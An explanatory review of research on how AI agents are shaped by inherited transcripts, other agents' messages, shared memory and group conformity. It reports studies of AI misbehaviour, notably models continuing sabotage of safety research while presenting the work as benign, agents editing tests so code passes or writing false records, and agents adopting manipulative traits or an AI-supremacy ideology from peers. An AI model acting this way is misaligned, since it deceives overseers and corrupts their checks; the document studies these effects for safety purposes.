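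The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was fully correct, even though the prompt was long, but their accuracy fell when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at producing a likely continuation of a text, and that after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

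This resembles the effect of an assistant's repeated mistakes in the *Pigeonholing* tests. It is less clear what the models are copying here, since a series of wrong totals contains no obvious rule. They may be imitating an unreliable assistant. But each total also depends on the one before it, so earlier mistakes give the model conflicting information about where to start, which could cause some of the new errors.

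Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as mistakes in such tasks is subjective.

### Whether reasoning protects a model

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. They also point out that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each new answer depend less on the previous ones. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models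 did not refer to their earlier answers.

Simply asking a model to think step by step did not have this effect. Gemma 3 models still became less accurate as errors accumulated, even when the history included worked steps for each answer. When the researchers left those steps out of the history, the models followed the format of the earlier turns and stopped writing steps, despite the instruction to write them. An instruction to check earlier answers helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its prompt, and accuracy then fell more sharply. The instruction hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made mistakes in the check itself.

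*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) also found that written reflection was only a partial remedy when small coding models retried problems they had failed. Models that saw their own failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. Reflecting on the failure first reduced these near-copies by about a third. Even so, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's solve rate was 6.1 percentage points lower with reflection than when it tried again without seeing its earlier attempt.

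The trading results only partly match those for Qwen3. Reasoning models resisted more after the first handover. In the clearest comparison, the goal reversal test, only the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the new goal. But reasoning didn't help Claude after the change of goal, and in the emergency room, pressure alone made the reasoning version drift but not the standard version. The two GPT-5 models resisted best in trading, but the study didn't include versions of them without reasoning, so their resistance may come from something else in their training.

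The mixed results could be partly due to whether the transcripts included reasoning. Every agent in the trading experiment was prompted to reason out loud before each decision, so the transcript GPT-4o-mini passed on included its arguments for drifting. In one run, for example, it identified the stock with the highest expected growth, then bought a different one because of environmental criticism. The Qwen3 models in the arithmetic task had no such arguments to read.

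The other difference is how much a model can fix by thinking again. It can recalculate a total from the dictionary and ignore every earlier answer. It can also reread the system prompt and recover the correct goal, as the reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini seem to have done. But it has to sell something to change the portfolio, and here those versions often fell short. Reasoning may therefore protect an agent's understanding of its goal better than it protects its subsequent actions.

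### Tests on models from 2026

Later tests use other tasks. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave four Claude models transcripts in which an AI research agent had begun to sabotage safety research. A separate model had written the transcripts, which included the agent's reasoning. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. None of the four sabotaged research when they started the work themselves.

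In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage from a history that included reasoning about it, the model discussed sabotage in its own reasoning while presenting the work as benign. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI warns that all four models could tell its scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved differently in the test than they would in real use.

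*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) tests more ordinary misconduct. A weaker model does something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record, and a stronger model then takes over the session. To pass, the stronger model must check the inherited work, repair it, tell the team and make no false claims. Frontier models passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves.

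Inertia may again explain much of that gap. In many cases, the new model flagged the cheat as wrong but left it in place. When an earlier model had edited a test so that its code would pass, OpenAI's Astra left the edited test alone, while Anthropic's Opus restored the original. A model that flags a cheat and leaves it in place has failed to repair the work, but it hasn't necessarily learned to cheat. A new cheat on a later part of the job would be evidence of imitation.

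In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), coding agents took over half-finished jobs from other models. When a less capable model took over from a more capable one, removing the transcript but keeping the edited files made the result worse. An inherited transcript can therefore help the model that continues it. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history helped GPT-4o mini stay on goal.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents in AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, just after a change to a database. They then edited the tool result to report success or failure and, independently, kept or undid the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, and the table shows how often they completed the task.

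| Tool result in the transcript | Change is in the database | Change is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 48.9% | 28.5% |
| Reports failure | 38.5% | 45.4% |

The models did best when the transcript was true. They did 17 percentage points worse after a false report of success than after a true report of failure, probably because they often didn't repeat a step that seemed to be done. Here the true or false information in the transcript changed their behavior, with no need for imitation.

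On another benchmark, an earlier agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, and the researchers put the correct value into the transcript in two ways. When they added a note that pointed out the error and gave the correct value, the new models got 66% of later targets right, compared with 51% with a neutral note. When they instead made it look as if the agent had entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one, the share fell from 50% to 44%. This second edit should have helped if the new models simply copied values from earlier actions. Pakhomov and colleagues think the models may use a transcript to work out what remains to be done, but this doesn't explain why most of the loss was on other parts of the grid. Copying a value is also different from picking up a habit, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from demonstrations.

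In the coding team, a new agent might take over a session that contains forty brief reports and an untested change to the payment code. If it doesn't mention that the old change is untested, it may simply have believed the transcript. To detect imitation, a developer can give the agent a new change to make and count how often it reports its own untested work without a warning, then repeat the runs with the same files but no transcript. Any difference between the two rates comes from the transcript, and the replay tests can help show whether the old reports acted as examples.

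## When agents talk to each other or share a memory

An agent that takes over a transcript reads finished work, while an agent in a conversation responds to another agent that is still writing. Each message can change the agent's reply, which then stays in its prompt as an example in its own voice for the next turn. The other agent may also argue, make offers or break promises, so its messages can influence the agent in ways other than as text to copy. Most studies of agents in conversation measure these effects together.

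### Games with a malicious player

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 traits in language models before and after they played games against each other. Four traits were anti-social, such as Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), six were pro-social, such as agreeableness, and two concerned risk. Each trait had 1,000 yes-or-no statements, and a model's score was the share of its answers that matched the trait.

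Each game had three players and lasted five rounds. In every round, each player sent one short message and then chose whether to cooperate or defect with each opponent separately. In the basic prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperated got 3 points each and two who defected got 1 each. If only one defected, that player got 5 points and the other got none. The researchers also used chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst result for both, and stag hunt, in which cooperation gives the highest score but only if the other player cooperates too.

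The player they measured always had the same system prompt, which called it a competitive game player and told it to follow the instructions. In one setting, both opponents had that prompt too. In the mixed setting, one opponent's prompt asked it to value honesty and the well-being of others, and the other's told it to win by any means, lying if necessary. The table shows how two of the scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed.

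| Model | Machiavellianism, identical players | Machiavellianism, mixed players | Agreeableness, identical players | Agreeableness, mixed players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.06 | +0.36 | −0.17 | −0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

Llama's rise of 0.06 among identical players was not statistically significant. With a malicious player, all four of Llama's anti-social scores rose by 0.31 to 0.38, and DeepSeek's rose by 0.16 to 0.28. But gpt-oss-120b ended the games more willing to cooperate with copies of itself, other AI systems and even opposing ones. Qwen's Machiavellianism fell by about the same amount in both settings. The researchers call the effect misalignment contagion, but the term fits only Llama and DeepSeek among the four models.

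Both settings had the same games, the same number of turns and the same competitive prompt for the measured player, so neither a longer prompt nor competition in general can explain why Llama changed so much more in the mixed setting. Chang and colleagues suggest that fading attention to the system prompt contributed to the changes. It may have contributed in both settings, although the final prompts averaged only about 1,200 to 1,850 tokens.

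The comparison can't separate the effect of what the malicious player wrote from the effect of what it did. In one transcript, the researchers had told the players that the winner would get a bonus and the lowest scorer would face shutdown. An opponent promised a Llama agent that it would cooperate, then defected. The agent asked it not to do that again, and the opponent replied, "No promises." In the next round, the agent defected against that opponent but kept cooperating with the third player.

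If the agent had picked up defection as a general habit, it should have defected against both opponents. Its behavior looks more like retaliation, which a player can learn from losing points. The opponent's message was, if anything, an example of offering to cooperate.

Retaliation is a weaker explanation for the trait scores, because the statements concern conduct in general, not that opponent. But by then the prompt also contained the agent's own defections, which may have acted as examples in its own voice. The model may also have answered in character, as a player in a ruthless game. To isolate the effect of the messages, someone could replay the games with the same moves and scores but with neutral text in place of the malicious player's chat.

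Payoffs can even reverse the direction of influence. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) relates each change in an agent's move to the moves of the peers it had observed. A positive coefficient means that agents moved toward those peers. The coefficient was 0.66 in stag hunt, where matching the others is rewarded, and −0.10 in El Farol, where a bar is worth visiting only when few others go. Agents that copied what they saw would have moved toward their peers in both games. The stag hunt result is less informative because imitation and sensible calculation lead to the same move there.

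### Slipping into the partner's role

Copying is easier to recognize when it works against the agent's goal. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent book a hotel room, buy a car or order supplies from a seller agent. They call it echoing when an agent drops its assigned role and adopts its partner's language or decisions. In one conversation, a hotel agent built on GPT-5 told the customer, "You're all set, Mr. Smith!" The customer agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the confirmation back and said it looked forward to welcoming Mr. Smith to the hotel.

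Across more than 2,500 conversations, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the type of deal. It averaged 37.7% for models that answered without reasoning and 32.8% for those that reasoned first, with practically no difference between low, medium and high reasoning effort. A developer who checked only whether the agents finished the job would have missed the echoing, because the researchers looked for it only in the roughly 93% of conversations that ended in a deal.

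The researchers also tested whether a vague role caused the echoing. One version of the customer agent's prompt specified that the agent represented only the customer and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Such instructions reduced echoing in some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in roughly two-thirds of conversations. New information is also an unlikely cause, because nothing in a hotel's offer gives a customer reason to speak as the hotel. Conformity to a group can't explain the echoing either, since the agent had only one partner.

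The main alternative to demonstration as an explanation is the role that models learn in post-training. Developers mostly train models to serve customers, so an agent playing the customer may fall back into the role of helpful assistant. Shekkizhar and colleagues favor this explanation, and customer agents did echo more than sellers in all three kinds of deal. If demonstration were the only cause, we would expect sellers to slip into the customer's role about as readily. But the researchers deliberately chose three models with low echoing rates as sellers, which may partly explain the difference.

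The printed examples support both explanations, copying and the trained role. The hotel customer repeated the seller's last message almost word for word, which looks like copying. In a supply deal, the seller said it had no details on a certain battery cell, and the customer, built on OpenAI's o3, replied with a full sales offer for 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. The seller's message contained no such offer to copy, so the trained role seems the better explanation in this case.

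Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, as expected if the partner's messages acted as accumulating examples. But conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so it usually began near the end, when the agents were closing the deal. A customer agent is unlikely to confirm a booking as if it were the hotel until there is a booking. The timing therefore doesn't show whether echoing came from accumulated examples or from the stage of the conversation.

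In a fourth setting, a patient agent consulted a doctor agent. Most models didn't echo at all, but Llama-3.1-8B echoed more often (30%) than in the deals (11.5%). The researchers think the clear difference in authority helps the agents stay in their roles. They also warn that echoing is harder to identify in a consultation, where both sides normally discuss the same findings.

The measured rate of echoing depends on which model scores the conversations. GPT-4o, the judge used, agreed with human reviewers in 91% of 150 cases. On another sample, it flagged echoing in 28.0% of conversations, while GPT-4.1 flagged it in 46.2%. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate. A useful follow-up would have the seller make the same offers in plain terms, without phrases such as "Is there anything else I can assist you with?" If the customer agent still used those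 phrases, they must have come from its training.

### Persuasion, reading and action

An agent may also change because another agent convinces it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four activities. In debates, two models argued opposite sides. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind. For reading, the researchers put political texts of up to 80,000 words in the prompt. For research, the model searched for material itself.

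The researchers asked the model to choose between two positions before and after each activity. They also gave it tasks in which each available action implied a position. For example, an agent that supports veganism would be expected to choose a vegan restaurant. The table shows how often the model's position changed.

| Model | Measure | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
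| GPT-5 | Stated position | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 | Action | 40.6% | 43.3% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stated position | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Action | 40.0% | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Stated position | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Action | 23.9% | 25.0% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Active persuasion seems to influence models much more than reading does, but the questions were different. The debates and persuasion concerned moral dilemmas and safety requests, many chosen because models disagreed about them, while the reading and research concerned political survey questions. Some of the changes might also have happened anyway, as they did when Hao and colleagues had models reconsider alone.

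A model's stated position and its actions can change by different amounts. After doing research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 1.7% of cases but its action in 9.9%. In the persuasion tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Someone who monitors a team of agents by asking them about their views could therefore miss a change in their behavior.

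The type of argument hardly affected how often GPT-5 changed its action. It did so in 40.0% to 43.9% of cases, whether the persuading model used facts, values, social norms, empathy or the views of prominent people. Appeals to what others think, which should work mainly through conformity, had no clear advantage over facts. The results don't show whether the arguments themselves mattered or whether ten rounds of opposition on any grounds would have had the same effect.

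Geng and colleagues tried to rule out specific information in a text as the reason models shift after reading it. They found the sentences most relevant to each survey question and either hid them or presented them alone. With conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted in 90.0% of cases after reading the full text and in the same percentage with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. They conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than specific information.

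However, Grok 4 also shifted in 90.0% of cases when it was given only the 50 most relevant sentences. Specific information may therefore be enough to cause the shift, although the rest of the text can cause it too. With three texts and ten topics, each figure covers only about 30 cases. A conservative book is also still recognizable as conservative when the relevant sentences are hidden, so the model can still infer the author's position.

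None of this requires demonstrations, because a political book doesn't contain examples of a model answering survey questions. Comparing an agent's behavior before and after a conversation therefore isn't enough to show that examples caused the change. If the coding agent's colleagues had argued that tests waste time, persuasion could explain the same rise in omitted warnings.

### Open appeals and hidden biases

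*Mind Viruses* (2026) gave one agent an ideology in its system prompt, let it message other agents, and measured whether the ideology ended up in their memory files. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model were susceptible to an ideology of AI supremacy, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. The messages advocated the ideology openly, so persuasion is enough to explain its spread. Immunity to such messages, like resistance to harmful examples, may not extend to short, accurate status notes.

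Conformity has also appeared outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that, during a cyberattack, cited "peers doing it" in their written reasoning as a reason to continue.

At the other extreme, some messages seem unrelated to the behavior they change. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied subliminal prompting, in which text biases a model toward a concept or trait even though the text is unrelated to it in meaning. They biased one agent and measured the others. They found that the bias weakened but persisted across networks of six agents, in both layouts they tested.

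The text is unrelated to the concept, so it can't pass on the bias through an open argument, an instruction or a stated fact. It also contains no visible habit to imitate, so this isn't demonstration in the usual sense. By contrast, a person who read the coding team's forty notes together would see what they have in common. A person who inspects messages for a subliminal bias may find nothing, so a developer would have to look for it in the agents' behavior.

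### Stored runs as examples

When agents share a memory, one can influence another without sending it a message. The software often pastes stored records of past runs into an agent's prompt as worked examples, so there is little doubt that they act as demonstrations.

Xiong and colleagues observed experience-following only as a correlation, but they also ran a more direct test with their driving agent. For each new task, the agent retrieved the same stored tasks as before, but the researchers replaced its recorded solutions with the known correct ones. Since the retrieved tasks and the new tasks were the same, any difference in success should come from the stored solutions.

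The agent did better with the corrected solutions from the start. The gap grew over time, whether the agent stored every run or only those a language model had approved. In a related test, the researchers added noise to a fixed memory. Success fell quickly within 500 runs, so faulty examples can do harm even when the agent's new mistakes never enter the memory.

When the agent stored only runs that were close to the known answers, however, the gap closed. After about 2,000 runs, it did better with its own solutions than with the correct ones. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that a model's own transcripts worked better than a person's. A slightly imperfect example may be easier for a model to use if it resembles the way the model works.

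The choice of stored runs matters more for some tasks than for others. The table shows the success rates of two other agents, one that writes code to answer questions about health records and one that identifies attacks on a network.

| Runs added to memory | Health records | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 60.7% |
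| Runs that matched the known answers | 38.9% | 63.3% |

Even in the most sensitive of these tasks, imitation is hard to separate from the use of information. A stored route through a similar traffic scene is evidence about the right route, so an agent that follows it may be using that evidence rather than just imitating it. The researchers also found that the agent did not closely follow some stored runs, even though the tasks looked alike.

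Each agent in these experiments had its own memory, so the experiments did not test shared memory. In a shared memory, some runs would come from other agents, but the software can present them in the same format as the agent's own, which would give the agent little reason to discount them.

### Errors that return in new lessons

Many systems store general lessons as well as records of past runs. In the coding team, for example, a model might read the morning's forty notes and write "Keep status reports to two words" in the shared memory. The next agent would receive the habit as an instruction. That one sentence could have as much effect as many notes, and it would affect agents that had never seen the channel.

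Deleting this lesson might not remove the habit. The agents that followed it would have left brief reports in the records of their runs, and a model that summarized those records could write the same lesson again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* calls this error reproduction. For a single new lesson, the probability that the whole sequence occurs is

P(exposed, faulty and stored) = P(exposed) × P(faulty, if exposed) × P(stored, if faulty and exposed)

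A new lesson is "exposed" if at least one of the runs it comes from had an old faulty lesson in its prompt. If the three probabilities were 50%, 40% and 50%, 10% of new lessons would be faulty, descended from an old faulty lesson, and stored. The formula covers one round of writing lessons, so it doesn't imply that errors multiply over time.

The paper looks for this pattern in the agents' records. It flags a lesson as faulty if the agents' success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower when they retrieved it than when they did not. In most of the six settings, lessons descended from a flagged one were more likely to be flagged, and the largest difference was 55 points.

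This is weak evidence that the faults passed from one lesson to the next. Agents will mostly retrieve a lesson about a difficult kind of task when they face that kind of task, so their success rate will be low even if the lesson is sound. The same will be true of later lessons about those tasks. The paper acknowledges that the result shows only an association.

Its controlled test of lessons is cleaner but small. Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with no lessons, with useful lessons, and with wrong lessons about the same procedures. It completed 23% without lessons, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The useful and wrong lessons had the same intended scope, so their content probably caused the difference in results. But the agent completed only about one task fewer with the wrong lessons than with none, which could easily be chance. The test also didn't measure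 whether the runs with wrong lessons would produce new wrong lessons.

In a longer experiment, agents wrote lessons for each task and either stored or discarded them after the task. On ALFWorld, a benchmark involving household objects, Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of tasks when it discarded the lessons and 26.7% when it stored them. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Both versions used lessons for the current task, so writing them can't explain the difference. The harm could still come from applying old lessons to tasks they don't fit, even if errors in those lessons don't lead to similar errors in new ones.

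Memory helped on average, despite the paper's title. Across three models and three benchmarks, agents succeeded in about 41% of tasks without memory, 49.0% with stored lessons and 53.5% with stored runs. Some individual results were much worse with memory, however. On ALFWorld, one older method of storing lessons reduced Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3% to 7.2%, though it raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 70.4% to 88.0%.

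These experiments measure whether an agent completes its task, which is a poor way to detect a habit like leaving out a warning. If the untested change to the payment code happens to work, a filter that keeps only successful runs will store the run along with its two-word report. To test whether such records change the agent's reports, a developer could give the agent the same job with three versions of the memory: empty, as stored, and with the missing warnings added to the old reports.

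## When many agents learn from one another

Most of the experiments so far fix what one agent reads and measure how it responds. In a working team, the next agent reads that response. Each agent adjusts to text from the others while they adjust to text from it. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) calls this mutual in-context learning. A short report from one agent could then spread through the whole team or affect no one beyond its first reader.

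### A naming game

Tanaka studied this with a naming game, a standard exercise in research on how conventions form. A group of agents chooses a name for an object from a list of allowed labels. No label is correct, and the agents get no reward. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker gives a label to a randomly chosen listener, and the listener adds that label to its memory.

In the mathematical model, each agent has a list of probabilities, *x*, with one entry per label. The speaker picks a label at random according to its own probabilities, and the listener then updates its list:

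*x* ← (1 − η)*x* + η*y*

Here *y* is the message, written as a list with 1 for the spoken label and 0 for the others. The adaptation rate, η, sets how far one message moves the listener, from 0, where the listener ignores the message, to 1, where it forgets everything but the message.

Suppose 24 agents each start by giving three labels equal probability, and η is 0.5. The first speaker happens to say A. The listener's probability for A rises from 33% to 67%, and its probabilities for B and C fall to 17% each. If this listener speaks next, it will probably say A, even though no agent preferred A at the start.

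The tie breaks only because the speaker has to pick one label, which conveys a certainty the speaker doesn't have. If the speaker could send its full list of probabilities, the listener would receive the same one third for each label that the listener already has, and nothing would ever change.

Later messages could just as well favor B or C, so the group has no tendency to move toward A in particular, but it has no tendency to return to the tie either. The average changes at random, and the changes get smaller as the agents become more certain, because a speaker that always says A adds no randomness. The group therefore tends to end up near agreement on one label, chosen by chance. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, after genetic drift, in which a gene variant can take over a population by chance.

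Polarization, *U*, measures how far the group has got. It is the sum of the squares of the group's average probabilities, so it equals 1/K in a tie between K labels and 1 in full agreement. Tanaka proved that sampling adds, on average, this much to *U* with each message in a group of N agents:

(η²/N²) × (1 − sum of squares of the speaker's probabilities)

This is only about 0.0003 for the first message in the example, but it is never negative, and it is zero only when the speaker is certain.

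### How long agreement takes

If the agents stay similar to one another, the number of exchanges needed to reach a given polarization is roughly

*t* ≈ (N²/η²) × ln[(1 − 1/K)/(1 − *U*)]

With 24 agents and η at 0.5, the first factor is 2,304. For three labels and a polarization of 0.9, the logarithm is about 1.9. The group therefore needs about 4,400 exchanges, or 182 rounds of 24 exchanges each. By then the leading label has an average probability of about 95%. A group twice as large would need four times as many exchanges and twice as many rounds. If each message contained several separately sampled labels, agreement would take proportionally longer, because a longer message reflects the speaker's uncertainty more accurately.

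Tanaka tested these predictions on groups of 2 to 32 agents built on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. The labels were meaningless five-character strings, and each agent's prompt listed the last ten labels it had heard. As predicted, the early rise in polarization was roughly proportional to 1/N², and the time to agreement was roughly proportional to N². In groups of four GPT-4o agents, longer messages also slowed the early drift by about the predicted amount.

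The figure of 182 rounds is a prediction, since these runs lasted only 30 rounds. The measured times to agreement also leave out any group that had not agreed by the end, which could make large groups look faster than they are. A constant η is a simplification because the first label an agent hears is the only one in its memory, while a later label replaces one of ten entries.

A more important difference between the coding team and these groups is that all its agents read the same channel. Tanaka did not study this case, but the update rule also covers it. If every message moves all the agents at once, each message closes on average a fraction η² of the remaining distance between *U* and 1. With η at 0.5, expected polarization passes 0.9 after about seven messages, regardless of the number of agents. With η at 0.1, it takes about 190. A shared channel may therefore produce a common habit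 far faster than private conversations would.

### Luck, bias and the size of the group

In another of Tanaka's experiments, GPT-4o agents had to choose between "Dog" and "Cat" as a name. With 8 agents, the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 it was always "Cat". GPT-4o apparently had a slight preference for "Cat" that chance could easily override in a small group but not in a large one.

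The theory gives an approximate formula for this. If a bias adds *d* to the log-odds of the favored label whenever an agent speaks, then

P(favored label wins) ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−N*d*/η))

When *d* is 0.02, an undecided agent picks the favored label 50.5% of the time. With η at 0.5, that label wins in 58% of groups of 8, 72% of groups of 24, 98% of groups of 100 and nearly all groups of 800. Chance messages largely cancel out in a large group, while the bias pushes every message in the same direction. Hundreds of agents can therefore reach unanimity because of a preference too weak to notice in any one of them.

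*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a game with payoffs. Two agents each named a word at the same time, gaining 100 points each if the words matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. The researchers recorded the probabilities of four models' responses to every possible memory, then used them to simulate groups too large to run directly.

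With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", groups that reached agreement chose "African" in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain was 2 agents for one combination of model and word pair and about 10,000 for another.

Some groups reversed their members' individual preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". For "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical individual tendencies, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

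A constant bias, as in Tanaka's formula, can't produce a reversal. A likely explanation is that an agent's preference changes once it has words in memory, and that some words influence it more than others. If so, a developer who tests one agent on an empty prompt could wrongly predict even the direction of the group's behavior.

When agents are rewarded for matching each other, as in stag hunt, it is hard to tell whether they are imitating or calculating their best move. Tanaka's agents received no payoff, but their prompt said that both players were choosing a label for the same thing, which the agents could have read as a hint to coordinate.

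Naming games also give the model little reason to prefer one option over another. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, a later version of Tanaka's paper, adds a test in which agents choose between municipal budget plans. It limits the theory to near-ties in which no reward or correct answer favors an option. The coding agent's choice is not a near-tie, because without peer messages the agent omits its warning only 2% of the time.

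*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) is modeled on Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, chose between words after seeing what other participants had chosen. When the others chose a word that the model itself sometimes gave, its answers moved toward that word by 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 points with ten.

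For words that the model did not normally give, the shift with ten participants was 30 points if the word was close to its usual answers, 24 points if further away and zero if very far away. On this evidence, even a unanimous group may be unable to spread a behavior that is completely unlike the model's usual behavior. Short status reports are already part of a coding agent's usual behavior, since it writes them whenever a job is trivial.

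### When a small shift grows

Whether a shift grows depends on how strongly each agent responds to the others and whether anything counteracts the shift. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured both in nine models. They used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects from immigration to cats and dogs. The agents were in groups, usually of 50. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and said which side it supported. It had no memory, and the prompt did not show its own previous opinion.

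Let M be the share of agents that hold opinion A minus the share that hold B. It runs from −1 (everyone holds B) to 1 (everyone holds A). For almost all models and opinions, the answers fitted the curve

P(agent chooses A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(M + *h*)])

where β is the pull of the majority and *h* is the model's own preference, positive if it favors A. The function tanh rises in an S shape from −1 to 1. This is the S-shaped curve of the belief model in another notation, with log-odds of 2β(M + *h*).

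The group settles where the curve's output equals the balance the agents already see, which is where M = tanh[β(M + *h*)]. The table shows, for some invented values, where large groups end up when the models prefer A.

| Majority pull (β) | Own preference (*h*) | Share holding B, if 10% start with B | Share holding B, if 90% start with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.4 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
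| 2 | 0.1 | 1% | 97% |

With a weak majority pull, the group settles at the same mixture wherever it starts. With a strong pull and a strong preference, B dies out even if almost everyone starts with it. In the last row, the preference is too weak to overcome a large majority, so B takes over if more than about 60% of agents hold it and fades if fewer do.

De Marzo and colleagues derived a boundary for this kind of trap. It requires β to be above 1 and the preference to be weaker than a limit that depends on β:

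|*h*| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × arctanh√(1 − 1/β)

For a β of 2, the limit is 0.27, which is why the two lower rows of the table differ.

By the same curve, when the group is near a settled balance, one extra agent on a given side brings over β(1 − M²) others on average. If this number is below 1, a small, temporary disturbance dies out. In the last row of the table, where 1% of agents hold B, one more agent switching to B brings over only about 0.1 others. Near an even split, the number is about 1.9, so the disturbance grows until the group approaches one side.

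By contrast, if something such as a new reporting template keeps nudging every agent in the same direction, the agents' reactions to one another add to its effect. If each agent that shifts causes an average of 0.5 others to shift, the total effect levels off at about twice the direct one. If the average is 0.1, the increase is only about 11%. A developer who knew this average could estimate how much a shift measured in a single agent would grow in the team.

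A trap occurred in groups of Gemma 3 27B agents. Groups that started evenly split settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", but when 90% of the agents started with the second opinion, nearly every group kept it. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels settled on renewable energy from any starting point. More than 60% of the opinion pairs were within the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavored side, the boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

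The researchers then gave a group of 50 agents 35 new members that never changed their opinion. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the researchers removed the new members. When the topic was energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. In a team within the boundary, removing the agent that started a habit might therefore have no effect, because the remaining agents now supply the examples.

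The prompts in these experiments contained little except the list of opinions, so the agents had almost nothing else to base an answer on. Because the list included no work to imitate, the effect looks more like conformity than learning from examples. The agents also saw only current opinions. In a work channel, old notes stay visible after their senders have changed their behavior, so a disturbance that would fade in this setup could last much longer.

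An agent's own goal can also limit how far other agents move it. *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyzes two simplified networks that take turns adjusting a shared estimate in a linear-regression problem. Each moves the estimate a small step toward its own target. In the simplest case, the estimate is one number and the targets are 0 and 10. If each agent moves the number a tenth of the way to its target, it ends up alternating between about 4.7 and 5.3. If the agent with target 10 moves it a fifth of the way instead, the number ends up alternating between about 6.4 and 7.1.

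For very small steps, each agent's remaining error is the distance between the two targets multiplied by the other agent's share of the total pull. The agents therefore settle on a compromise between their targets, and further conversation doesn't bring them closer to either one. Unlike in the naming game, each target keeps pulling on its agent, as a system prompt might. The theory assumes that an agent's reply is a calculated step toward its target. The researchers' tests with GPT-5-mini put the formula for that step in the prompt, so ordinary messages may not follow the formula.

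### Imitation when it pays

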